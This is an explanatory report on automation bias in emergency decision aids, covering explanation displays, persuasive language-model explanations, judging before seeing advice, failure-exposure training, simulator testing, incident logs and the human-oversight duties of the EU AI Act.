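### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

Transparency means showing what an aid is doing and why. A common scheme has three levels: the aid's goal, the reasons for its advice, and the predicted result of following it. Some versions also show uncertainty. An operator who can see the reasons should, in principle, be able to notice when a reason is bad.

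van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency generally helped people respond to an aid's proposals, and workload rose in only two of the experiments. Its effect on speed varied, with quicker responses in some tasks and slower ones in others. However, 12 of the experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise.

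The review's best evidence for control rooms comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the screens showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, among other additions. Operators found the task less complex and responded faster to faults. Spoken messages that explained what had failed and why improved operators' situation awareness, but messages that reported only what had failed did not.

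In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays didn't improve awareness or performance, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked less information. The displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. At the tank, the reason for a diagnosis should therefore appear beside the nitrogen flow reading, where the operator can compare the two.

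In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) measured responses to right advice separately from responses to wrong advice. In the first of two experiments, 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. They had up to 24 seconds to decide, with advice from an automated aid that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of detection. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each measure and how it had calculated the scores.

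More information could help people tell right advice from wrong, or it could simply make them agree more often. Signal detection theory separates these effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they are more inclined to accept advice.

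| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Tendency to agree (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Wrong advice accepted, estimated from the two rows above | about 28% | about 33% |
| All decisions correct, estimated for an aid that is right 80% of the time | about 85% | about 87% |

The estimates are rough because they apply the formula to group averages, and the measured difference in rejecting wrong advice was not statistically significant. But they show how accuracy and over-reliance can rise together. For every 100 pieces of advice, the fuller display adds about three correct acceptances and one wrong acceptance. If accepting wrong advice does more than about 3.5 times as much damage as rejecting right advice, the fuller display is worse despite its higher accuracy.

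Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of their experiments with this kind of task. The fuller display helped people accept right advice, made their correct decisions faster and lowered their workload. It didn't help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

One reason for this pattern may be that an explanation makes it much easier to confirm right advice than to refute wrong advice. When the aid was wrong, it had missed a factor, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display showed the mistake, but participants had to compare it with the map to notice, which can take nearly as much work as deciding without help. A detailed display may also make an aid look more competent, and trust did rise in the pooled results.

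An accurate explanation can also support a wrong diagnosis. "The controller has failed because the flow is low while automatic control is on" reports the tank's readings correctly, but a failed nitrogen supply would produce the same readings. A better message would be: "A failed supply would look the same. If opening the valve doesn't raise the flow, switch to the backup." It takes about five seconds to read at an ordinary speed and shows the operator how to tell if the advice is wrong.

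### Letting operators ask for more detail

People might read an explanation more carefully if they choose to see it than if it is always on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting participants choose the basic or the fuller display for each mission. In the first experiment, participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions, and 12 of the 73 never chose it. In the second, which gave 88 students up to 30 seconds per mission, they chose it on 43% of missions, and 21 never did.

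Having the choice didn't make decisions more accurate than either fixed display. In the first experiment, it led people to accept slightly more correct advice than the basic display did, but it also made them more inclined to agree and increased their workload. There was no such increase in workload in the second experiment.

Participants in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues asked for more detail on missions that looked difficult, but they did not ask more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An operator might therefore skip the explanation in an emergency that looks simple, even if a wrong decision would destroy a tank. The researchers suggest testing whether a difficulty score would help people choose when to ask for more detail. In a control room, the aid could open the explanation automatically when two diagnoses are nearly tied and keep it closed otherwise.

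### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any advice. Marusich and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people recruited online, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

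GPT-4o's explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase from explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance significantly, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. GPT-4o is an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect newer models to give a very different result.

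The experiment's measured times also understate how long the explanations took, because each one appeared word by word and the clock started only when the text was complete. Even with that time excluded, people took longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. An operator with three minutes may be able to spare that, but if the explanation only gives reasons for the aid's own answer, the time would be better spent looking at the flow meter.

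### Making the evidence easier to compare

A display can also reduce over-reliance by making it easier to decide without the aid. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people up to 20 seconds to choose the quickest of four coffee machines in a real two-floor building, weighing walking distance against the queue. In half the trials, an AI suggested a machine and picked the best one five times out of eight.

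Participants wore a headset that showed either a flat map or an "X-ray" view, in which the machines and queues appeared in their real positions behind the walls. The X-ray view made over-reliance about twice as common, at 1.41 cases per eight trials compared with 0.72 with the map. Three of the eight suggestions were not the best option, so people followed roughly 47% of these with the X-ray view and 24% with the map. The researchers had expected the X-ray view to help because people wouldn't have to relate a map to the building.

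People scored one point for choosing the best machine, half a point for either of the two middling ones and nothing for the worst. With the X-ray view, their median score was 0.66 without the AI and 0.70 with it, below the AI's own 0.75. With the map, it was 0.88 with or without the AI. When the AI helped, each decision took 12.1 seconds with the map and 13.0 with the X-ray view.

Interviews suggest that the X-ray view did badly because machines behind a wall looked close even when the walk was long, and the figures in a queue hid one another. People who struggled to compare the options used the AI's suggestion as a starting point. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they preferred to choose first and then check their choice against the AI. A simple overview can therefore leave time for independent judgement even within 20 seconds, at least for a choice between four coffee machines.

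The X-ray view did help people point to the machine they had chosen. A headset for evacuating a building might therefore show a map for choosing an exit and the X-ray view for finding it. In a control room, a small table comparing the flow, the set point and the pressure may do more to prevent over-reliance than a realistic picture of the tank.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The people who made their own choice from the map were not required to. A designer could require it by hiding the advice until the operator has given an answer. This should keep operators from anchoring on the advice, which means starting from it and adjusting too little.

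In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how the timing of AI advice affects people's judgements. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI gave its own rating, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group gave a judgement before seeing the AI's rating, while the other saw the rating first. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's rating.

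| Result | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The large difference in the top row mainly shows that wrong advice does harm, because people who judged first hadn't yet seen the advice. The middle row tests the remedy, and the difference there was not statistically significant. Many people who had judged correctly moved away from the right answer when they saw the wrong rating.

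Only 25 of the 150 participants fully adopted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. People rating guilt can choose a middle option, but an operator must either switch to the backup nitrogen or not. The experiment therefore doesn't show what those 67 people would have chosen without a middle option.

Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people and nine clearer cases, in which people gave their own judgements of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, while those who saw the advice first gave 28. But 21.1% of the people who judged first later accepted wrong advice at least once, compared with 24.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the advice first also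 no longer gave people an early advantage when the advice was right.

Other studies have found a larger benefit. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice performed better and followed it less, though they still sometimes followed it. Buçinca and colleagues call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick, automatic decision and makes the person think. Marusich and colleagues cite a comparison of several remedies for over-reliance on language models, in which some reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

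Having operators make their own diagnosis before they see the advice also makes agreement informative. Suppose there are two possible faults, the operator's diagnosis is right 70% of the time and the aid's is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 66% of cases, and the shared answer is then right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the aid is right about 79% of the time. The operator can act quickly on an agreed diagnosis and use any spare time to examine disagreements. If the operator sees the advice first, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the advice is right.

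This delays the advice while the operator makes an unaided diagnosis. The aid could still give the early warning that probably saved much of the time in the formaldehyde experiment, and hide only its diagnosis. It could display the question "Controller, supply or not sure?" and show its answer after 20 seconds at most, which is about a tenth of the time available if the operator has three and a half minutes to decide. But a pilot whose aircraft is already stalling should see the advice immediately.

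### Why an "acknowledge" button adds little

Many systems prompt the operator to acknowledge or confirm advice. This usually takes about a second and shows only that the operator pressed a button, not whether they checked anything.

Agudo and colleagues based their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. Officials can confirm or change its rating, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures alone don't show whether officials over-rely on the system, because the agreement rate covers all ratings, while the 18% covers only the high-risk ones. If most prisoners get a correct low-risk rating, much of the agreement could be justified.

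The buttons can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the experiment had the same two options and mostly changed the incorrect rating. They had clear evidence and only a few cases to judge, whereas an official may have many. Changing a RisCanvi rating also takes officials more effort because, according to Agudo and colleagues, a second person must validate the change. This rule is meant as a safeguard, but it may discourage officials from correcting the system.

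An aid for emergencies should make it as easy to reject advice as to accept it, and its confirmation step should require a small piece of evidence. For example, the operator at the tank could enter the current nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis. This might take five seconds, and the software could immediately flag a reading that didn't fit the diagnosis. NuHF-Claw requires the operator to approve every action, but this has the same weakness as a bare confirmation button if they can approve without looking. The automatic check on the recommended valve setting takes none of the operator's time, but it can't detect a wrong diagnosis.

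Even entering a required reading can become routine. If the aid also displays the flow next to the entry box, operators will probably copy the number without thinking about it. They are more likely to keep paying attention to a question that appears only for risky or uncertain actions.

### Displays that respond to too much or too little trust

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when an aid's performance changes or its advice conflicts with other information. A display could try to help by estimating the operator's trust from their behaviour. If the operator accepted advice without opening the relevant screen, the display might highlight the reading most likely to contradict the advice. If they kept rejecting advice, it might show more of the supporting evidence.

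The difficulty is that following good advice looks the same whether or not the operator has checked it. Take an aid that is right 95% of the time. An operator who never checks accepts everything. A careful one who rejects 60% of wrong advice and 3% of right advice still accepts:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 94%

One accepted recommendation is therefore almost no evidence of over-reliance. If the two kinds of operator are equally common, it would take about 39 acceptances in a row for the odds to reach ten to one that the operator never checks, but a single emergency may involve only a handful of recommendations.

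A better clue is whether the operator looked at the relevant reading, which eye tracking or screen logs could show within seconds. But people can look at a reading without taking it in, and an experienced operator may already know the answer. If the display asked everyone who skipped a check to look again, about 19 in 20 of those requests would delay someone following correct advice, assuming people skip checks equally often for correct and wrong advice.

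The display could avoid most of these delays by intervening only when the operator hasn't checked the flow reading and the aid's confidence is low. Highlighting the reading then would add almost no delay. Blocking the valve until the operator answered a question would be reasonable only if there was time and the action was hard to undo.

Correcting too little trust is riskier than correcting too much. An operator who rejects the advice may be wrong or may have noticed an error that the aid missed, and the aid can't detect which. A persuasive message could lead a careful operator to abandon the right answer. It is safer for the aid to ask which reading the operator disagrees with, or to show the reading that would settle the question, and then leave the decision to the operator.

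### Choosing a display for the time available

The right display depends on how long the operator has to decide. The times below are approximate because they vary with reading speed, practice and the difficulty of the fault.

| Time to decide | What the aid should present | Approximate cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, such as an aircraft stall | One command, if the aid has proved reliable in that situation, with a simple sign of its confidence | About 1 second for the confidence sign | The operator follows a wrong command |
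| Minutes, such as the tank losing pressure | The likely fault, the aid's confidence, the main alternative and the reading that would tell them apart | 5 to 10 seconds | The operator reads only the likely fault |
| Minutes, with an early warning | The warning first, then a quick question about the cause, then the aid's diagnosis | Up to 20 seconds | The operator gives up a correct judgement when the advice appears |
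| Longer, such as a slow fault that develops over hours | An independent diagnosis by the operator, the aid's full reasons and, where they disagree, a second person's view | Several minutes | A long explanation persuades people without helping them find mistakes |

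## Training, testing and legal duties

A good display makes checking quicker, but operators also need a reason to check. An employer can tell them that the aid is sometimes wrong, or let them see it fail during training.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared these two kinds of training. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised the alarm, diagnosed each fault and listed the steps to fix it. All the students practised finding faults by hand and were warned to cross-check the aid. In an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid missed two of them for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

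The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who didn't notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who didn't notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

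By the second miss the groups were nearly equal, presumably because the warned group had now seen a failure too. People seem to learn to watch the plant after a single failure, and they are much better off learning this in a simulator than at a real tank.

But the training did little to help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to treat the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools, even when one program supplies both.

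Operators at the formaldehyde tank would therefore need at least two exercises. In one, the aid would give no warning while the pressure fell. In the other, it would report a controller fault when the nitrogen supply had failed. An adaptive aid can also hide information the operator needs, and operators would probably need a separate exercise for that.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the lesson lasts. In the study, 88 students used a similar aid, which misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the session. Half of them had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

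| Right diagnoses just before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of people who hadn't seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with under 5% of those who had. Nearly all of that difference comes from the top row. After 20 right diagnoses, which took two hours, three people who hadn't seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had. These numbers are too small to show that the effect of seeing a failure fades, and people who had seen one kept checking slightly more of the relevant readings throughout the two hours (97% against 92%). But the results are no reason to assume that one exercise a year is enough.

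Only 20% of the untrained group followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment, compared with 74% of students in the smaller one. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of fault-finding without the aid. The experiments differed in other ways too, but ordinary practice in diagnosis may protect people at least as well as warnings about the aid.

Checking more readings does not always stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it, but four of those five seem to have had little or no awareness of what the readings showed. A trainer could ask operators to say, before they open a reading, what value would prove the aid wrong. At the tank, an operator might say, "If I've opened the valve and the flow is still below 3.5, it isn't the controller."

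### Instructions and second operators

In the 144-student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, pairs did no better than people working alone, even at noticing events the aid didn't announce. However, the second person in each pair had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment didn't test a second person whose only job was to check. Both members of a pair also received the same announcements from the aid. At the tank, a second operator would probably add more by working out the fault from the instruments before hearing the aid's answer.

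The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction:

| What the experimenters told people | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make certain errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Ordering people to check had no clear effect by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed by about a third, which is worthwhile for a few minutes of teaching. But they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation didn't help with events the aid failed to announce.

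Telling people about errors helped in an office task too. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more, but those who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not. However, Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their accuracy did reduce automation bias. Reminding operators that they are responsible doesn't show them where the aid is weak, as a specific warning would, such as that it confuses a failed supply with a failed controller.

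### Taking back the controls

Operators can also lose the habit of monitoring an aid that has run without trouble for a long time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested temporarily returning the automated task to them. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it failed.

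The simulation ran for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over. A third group left the task automated throughout. All three groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups that had used manual control noticed significantly more failures than the third group.

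The second method is more efficient because it leaves alone operators who are already watching well. But a fixed schedule is simpler, because the second method requires software that can measure how well each operator is watching, and it can do so only when there are failures to notice. Failures are so rare in a reliable plant that the employer would have to stage some.

The 1996 experiment measured how well people monitored but did not test whether they kept their manual skills. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies in which adaptive automation helped maintain skills that heavy automation erodes. This is plausible for handling a valve, since an operator who held the tank pressure by hand for ten minutes on each of 200 shifts a year would get about 33 hours of practice. The automatic controller could stand by to take over if the pressure left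 its safe range.

The practice period wouldn't train operators to diagnose a failed nitrogen supply, because nothing would have failed. They need a simulator for that. The plant should also cancel the practice period as soon as a serious alarm sounds, and show clearly who is controlling the valve, because each extra handover could cause confusion.

### Testing before deployment

A supplier can measure an aid's accuracy without involving operators, but testing whether it makes a plant safer requires the plant's own operators to use it in a simulator, with the usual staffing and distractions. The test has to include emergencies in which the aid is wrong, because otherwise a team that obeyed every message would get a perfect score.

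| Part of the test | What the operators face | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Faults the aid diagnoses correctly | How much right advice they reject, and how long the plant takes to become safe |
| Wrong advice | A believable misdiagnosis that the instruments contradict | How much wrong advice they follow, and how soon they reverse it |
| No warning | A fault the aid misses | How many operators notice it, and when |
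| Alarm flood | Right and wrong advice while many alarms sound | The same counts, kept separate from the quiet runs |
| Loss of the aid | The screen goes blank or freezes after the first step | Time to the next correct action, and any steps skipped or repeated |
| No aid | The same faults with the ordinary displays | A baseline for everything above |

The flood needs its own row because the formaldehyde aid sped up the response to simple faults but gave no clear benefit in the flood. Losing the aid matters because operators may not know which steps remain, for example if it goes blank after they have reduced the pump power but before they have switched to the backup nitrogen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids they tested. A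 frozen screen is probably more dangerous than a blank one, because operators can mistake old advice for new.

A person's response to wrong advice is hard to test more than once. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the share of warned students who failed to notice a fault the aid had missed fell from 80% to 22% after the first such miss. Averaging the two gives 51%, but 80% is the better estimate for an operator who has never seen the aid fail. Testers should analyse each person's response to their first piece of wrong advice separately.

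The test therefore needs many operators. If 20 operators each get one piece of wrong advice and nobody follows it, the true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the tester would need 59 operators, none of whom followed the advice. Few plants employ that many, so suppliers would have to pool results from several sites.

Separate counts matter because a single score can hide a trade-off. In a hypothetical example, each of 60 operators gets five correct recommendations and one wrong one.

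| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Right advice rejected | 15 of 300 (5%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| All mistakes | 27 of 360 (7.5%) | 51 of 360 (14.2%) |

The retraining prevented six cases of over-reliance but added 30 cases of under-reliance, so it looks like a failure on the overall score. It was still worthwhile in this test if following wrong advice does more than five times as much damage as rejecting right advice. In service, wrong advice should be much rarer than one in six, so following it would have to do even more damage by comparison for the retraining to be worthwhile.

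The plant should decide before the test which results would rule out using the aid. Aviation has started to do this. CORDIS lists a provisional validation framework, with success criteria and measurement methods, among the documents from the EU project that included the startle assistant.

### What an investigator needs from the logs

After an accident, "the operator accepted the recommendation" explains very little. An investigator needs to know what the aid received, what it displayed, what the operator looked at and what the plant did next, all on the same clock. An invented log for the tank might read:

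| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Flow 3.1, pressure 0.991, automatic control on |
| 14:02:12 | Aid displays "controller failed, 60%; supply failed, 35%" |
| 14:02:24 | Operator accepts and sets the valve to 5.6, without opening the flow graph |
| 14:02:34 | Flow still 3.1; aid changes its diagnosis to "supply failed" |
| 14:04:05 | Operator switches to the backup supply |

The aid corrected its diagnosis after ten seconds, and the operator took another 91 seconds to act. The log should also show whether the new diagnosis was visible or behind another window, and how many alarms arrived during those 91 seconds. If the aid is adaptive, investigators need to see each change in the help it gave, the estimate that triggered the change and any information the aid hid. They also need the software version, because a later update may produce a different output from the same readings.

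Click logs can show how much an operator checked. Bahner and colleagues identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many each person opened before ordering the repair. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. A plant could use the same measure in training to find people who had stopped checking, but using it on ordinary shifts would raise the problem of surveillance again.

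Reichenbach and colleagues found that people can click on a reading without taking it in. They stopped the simulation at the moment of decision and asked people what they had seen. After a real emergency, an investigator has to ask later, when memory is less reliable. Some pilots in the engine-fire experiment remembered warning signs that had never appeared. The investigator should therefore compare the interview with the log rather than rely on only one of them.

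### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, its list of these in Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help.

An aid for grid operators could fall under the first entry, and software like the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert would probably fall under the second. The formaldehyde plant's aid is a less clear case, because chemical production isn't on the list. It might still count as high-risk under the rules for products such as pressure equipment, if it served as a safety component of one.

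Much therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the EU narrowed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't qualify. An aid that diagnoses a dangerous loss of pressure should still count, since assisting the operator isn't its only purpose. But the wording gives suppliers a reason to describe such an aid as mere assistance. This problem doesn't affect the emergency-call entry, which doesn't use the term "safety component".

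For high-risk systems, the duty of human oversight is in Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the amendment. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it in a way that enables those people to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
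- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Some of these measures can be built into the product, while others can be steps that the provider identifies and the deployer, the organisation using the system, carries out. Failure-exposure training would fit the second kind well. A stop button alone would not help an operator much if they had forgotten how to run the tank without the aid.

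The Act as adopted also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An accident investigation can easily last longer than that.

None of these duties binds suppliers or employers yet. The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. According to the amending regulation, the original timetable was too burdensome because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

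### Aircraft and nuclear plants

A cockpit assistant such as FOCUS falls mainly under EU aviation law rather than Annex III. Under the AI Act, lawmakers are to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new aviation rules, and the 2026 regulation also amends the main aviation law. In 2024 the European aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, designed to match the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

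Nuclear regulators have so far worked mostly from their existing safety rules. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear work, which cover human factors and the consequences of AI failure. The regulators advise developers to build on existing nuclear standards while there are no AI-specific ones. The principles are advisory and set no limit on how often operators may follow a wrong diagnosis. In the EU, a control-room aid at a nuclear power station could fall under the AI Act's entry for electricity supply if it counted as a safety component.

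### Is awareness enough?

The awareness duty is weak because an operator could read about automation bias in the supplier's manual, agree with the description and still follow a wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either experts or novices. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by concentrating on providers, deals inadequately with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The duty is also hard to enforce because an inspector can't observe awareness.

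The review is right if "prevent" means "eliminate". But explaining the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed, so the duty has some value. The greater danger is that a company treats the duty as sufficient. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking the system.

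The best reply to the objection is that Article 14 also requires design that makes oversight effective, and an inspector can test a design. The supplier decides whether the flow reading appears beside the diagnosis, while the employer decides how many alarms one person handles, whether a second operator is free to check, and how often crews practise without the aid. As adopted, the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment softened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

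A more radical answer would move the burden from the operator to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by the scholar Green to make organisations justify using an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. For a control room, this could mean showing that operators do better with the aid than without it, including when the aid is wrong. Such a review can't catch a misdiagnosis during an emergency, so operators would still need the means and the skill to overrule the aid.

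Article 14 doesn't define "effectively", so a supplier could claim to comply whether its aid misled one operator in 20 or half of them. The overdue technical standards could close that gap by requiring a test in which the aid gives some wrong advice, and by setting a maximum share of that wrong advice that operators may follow.
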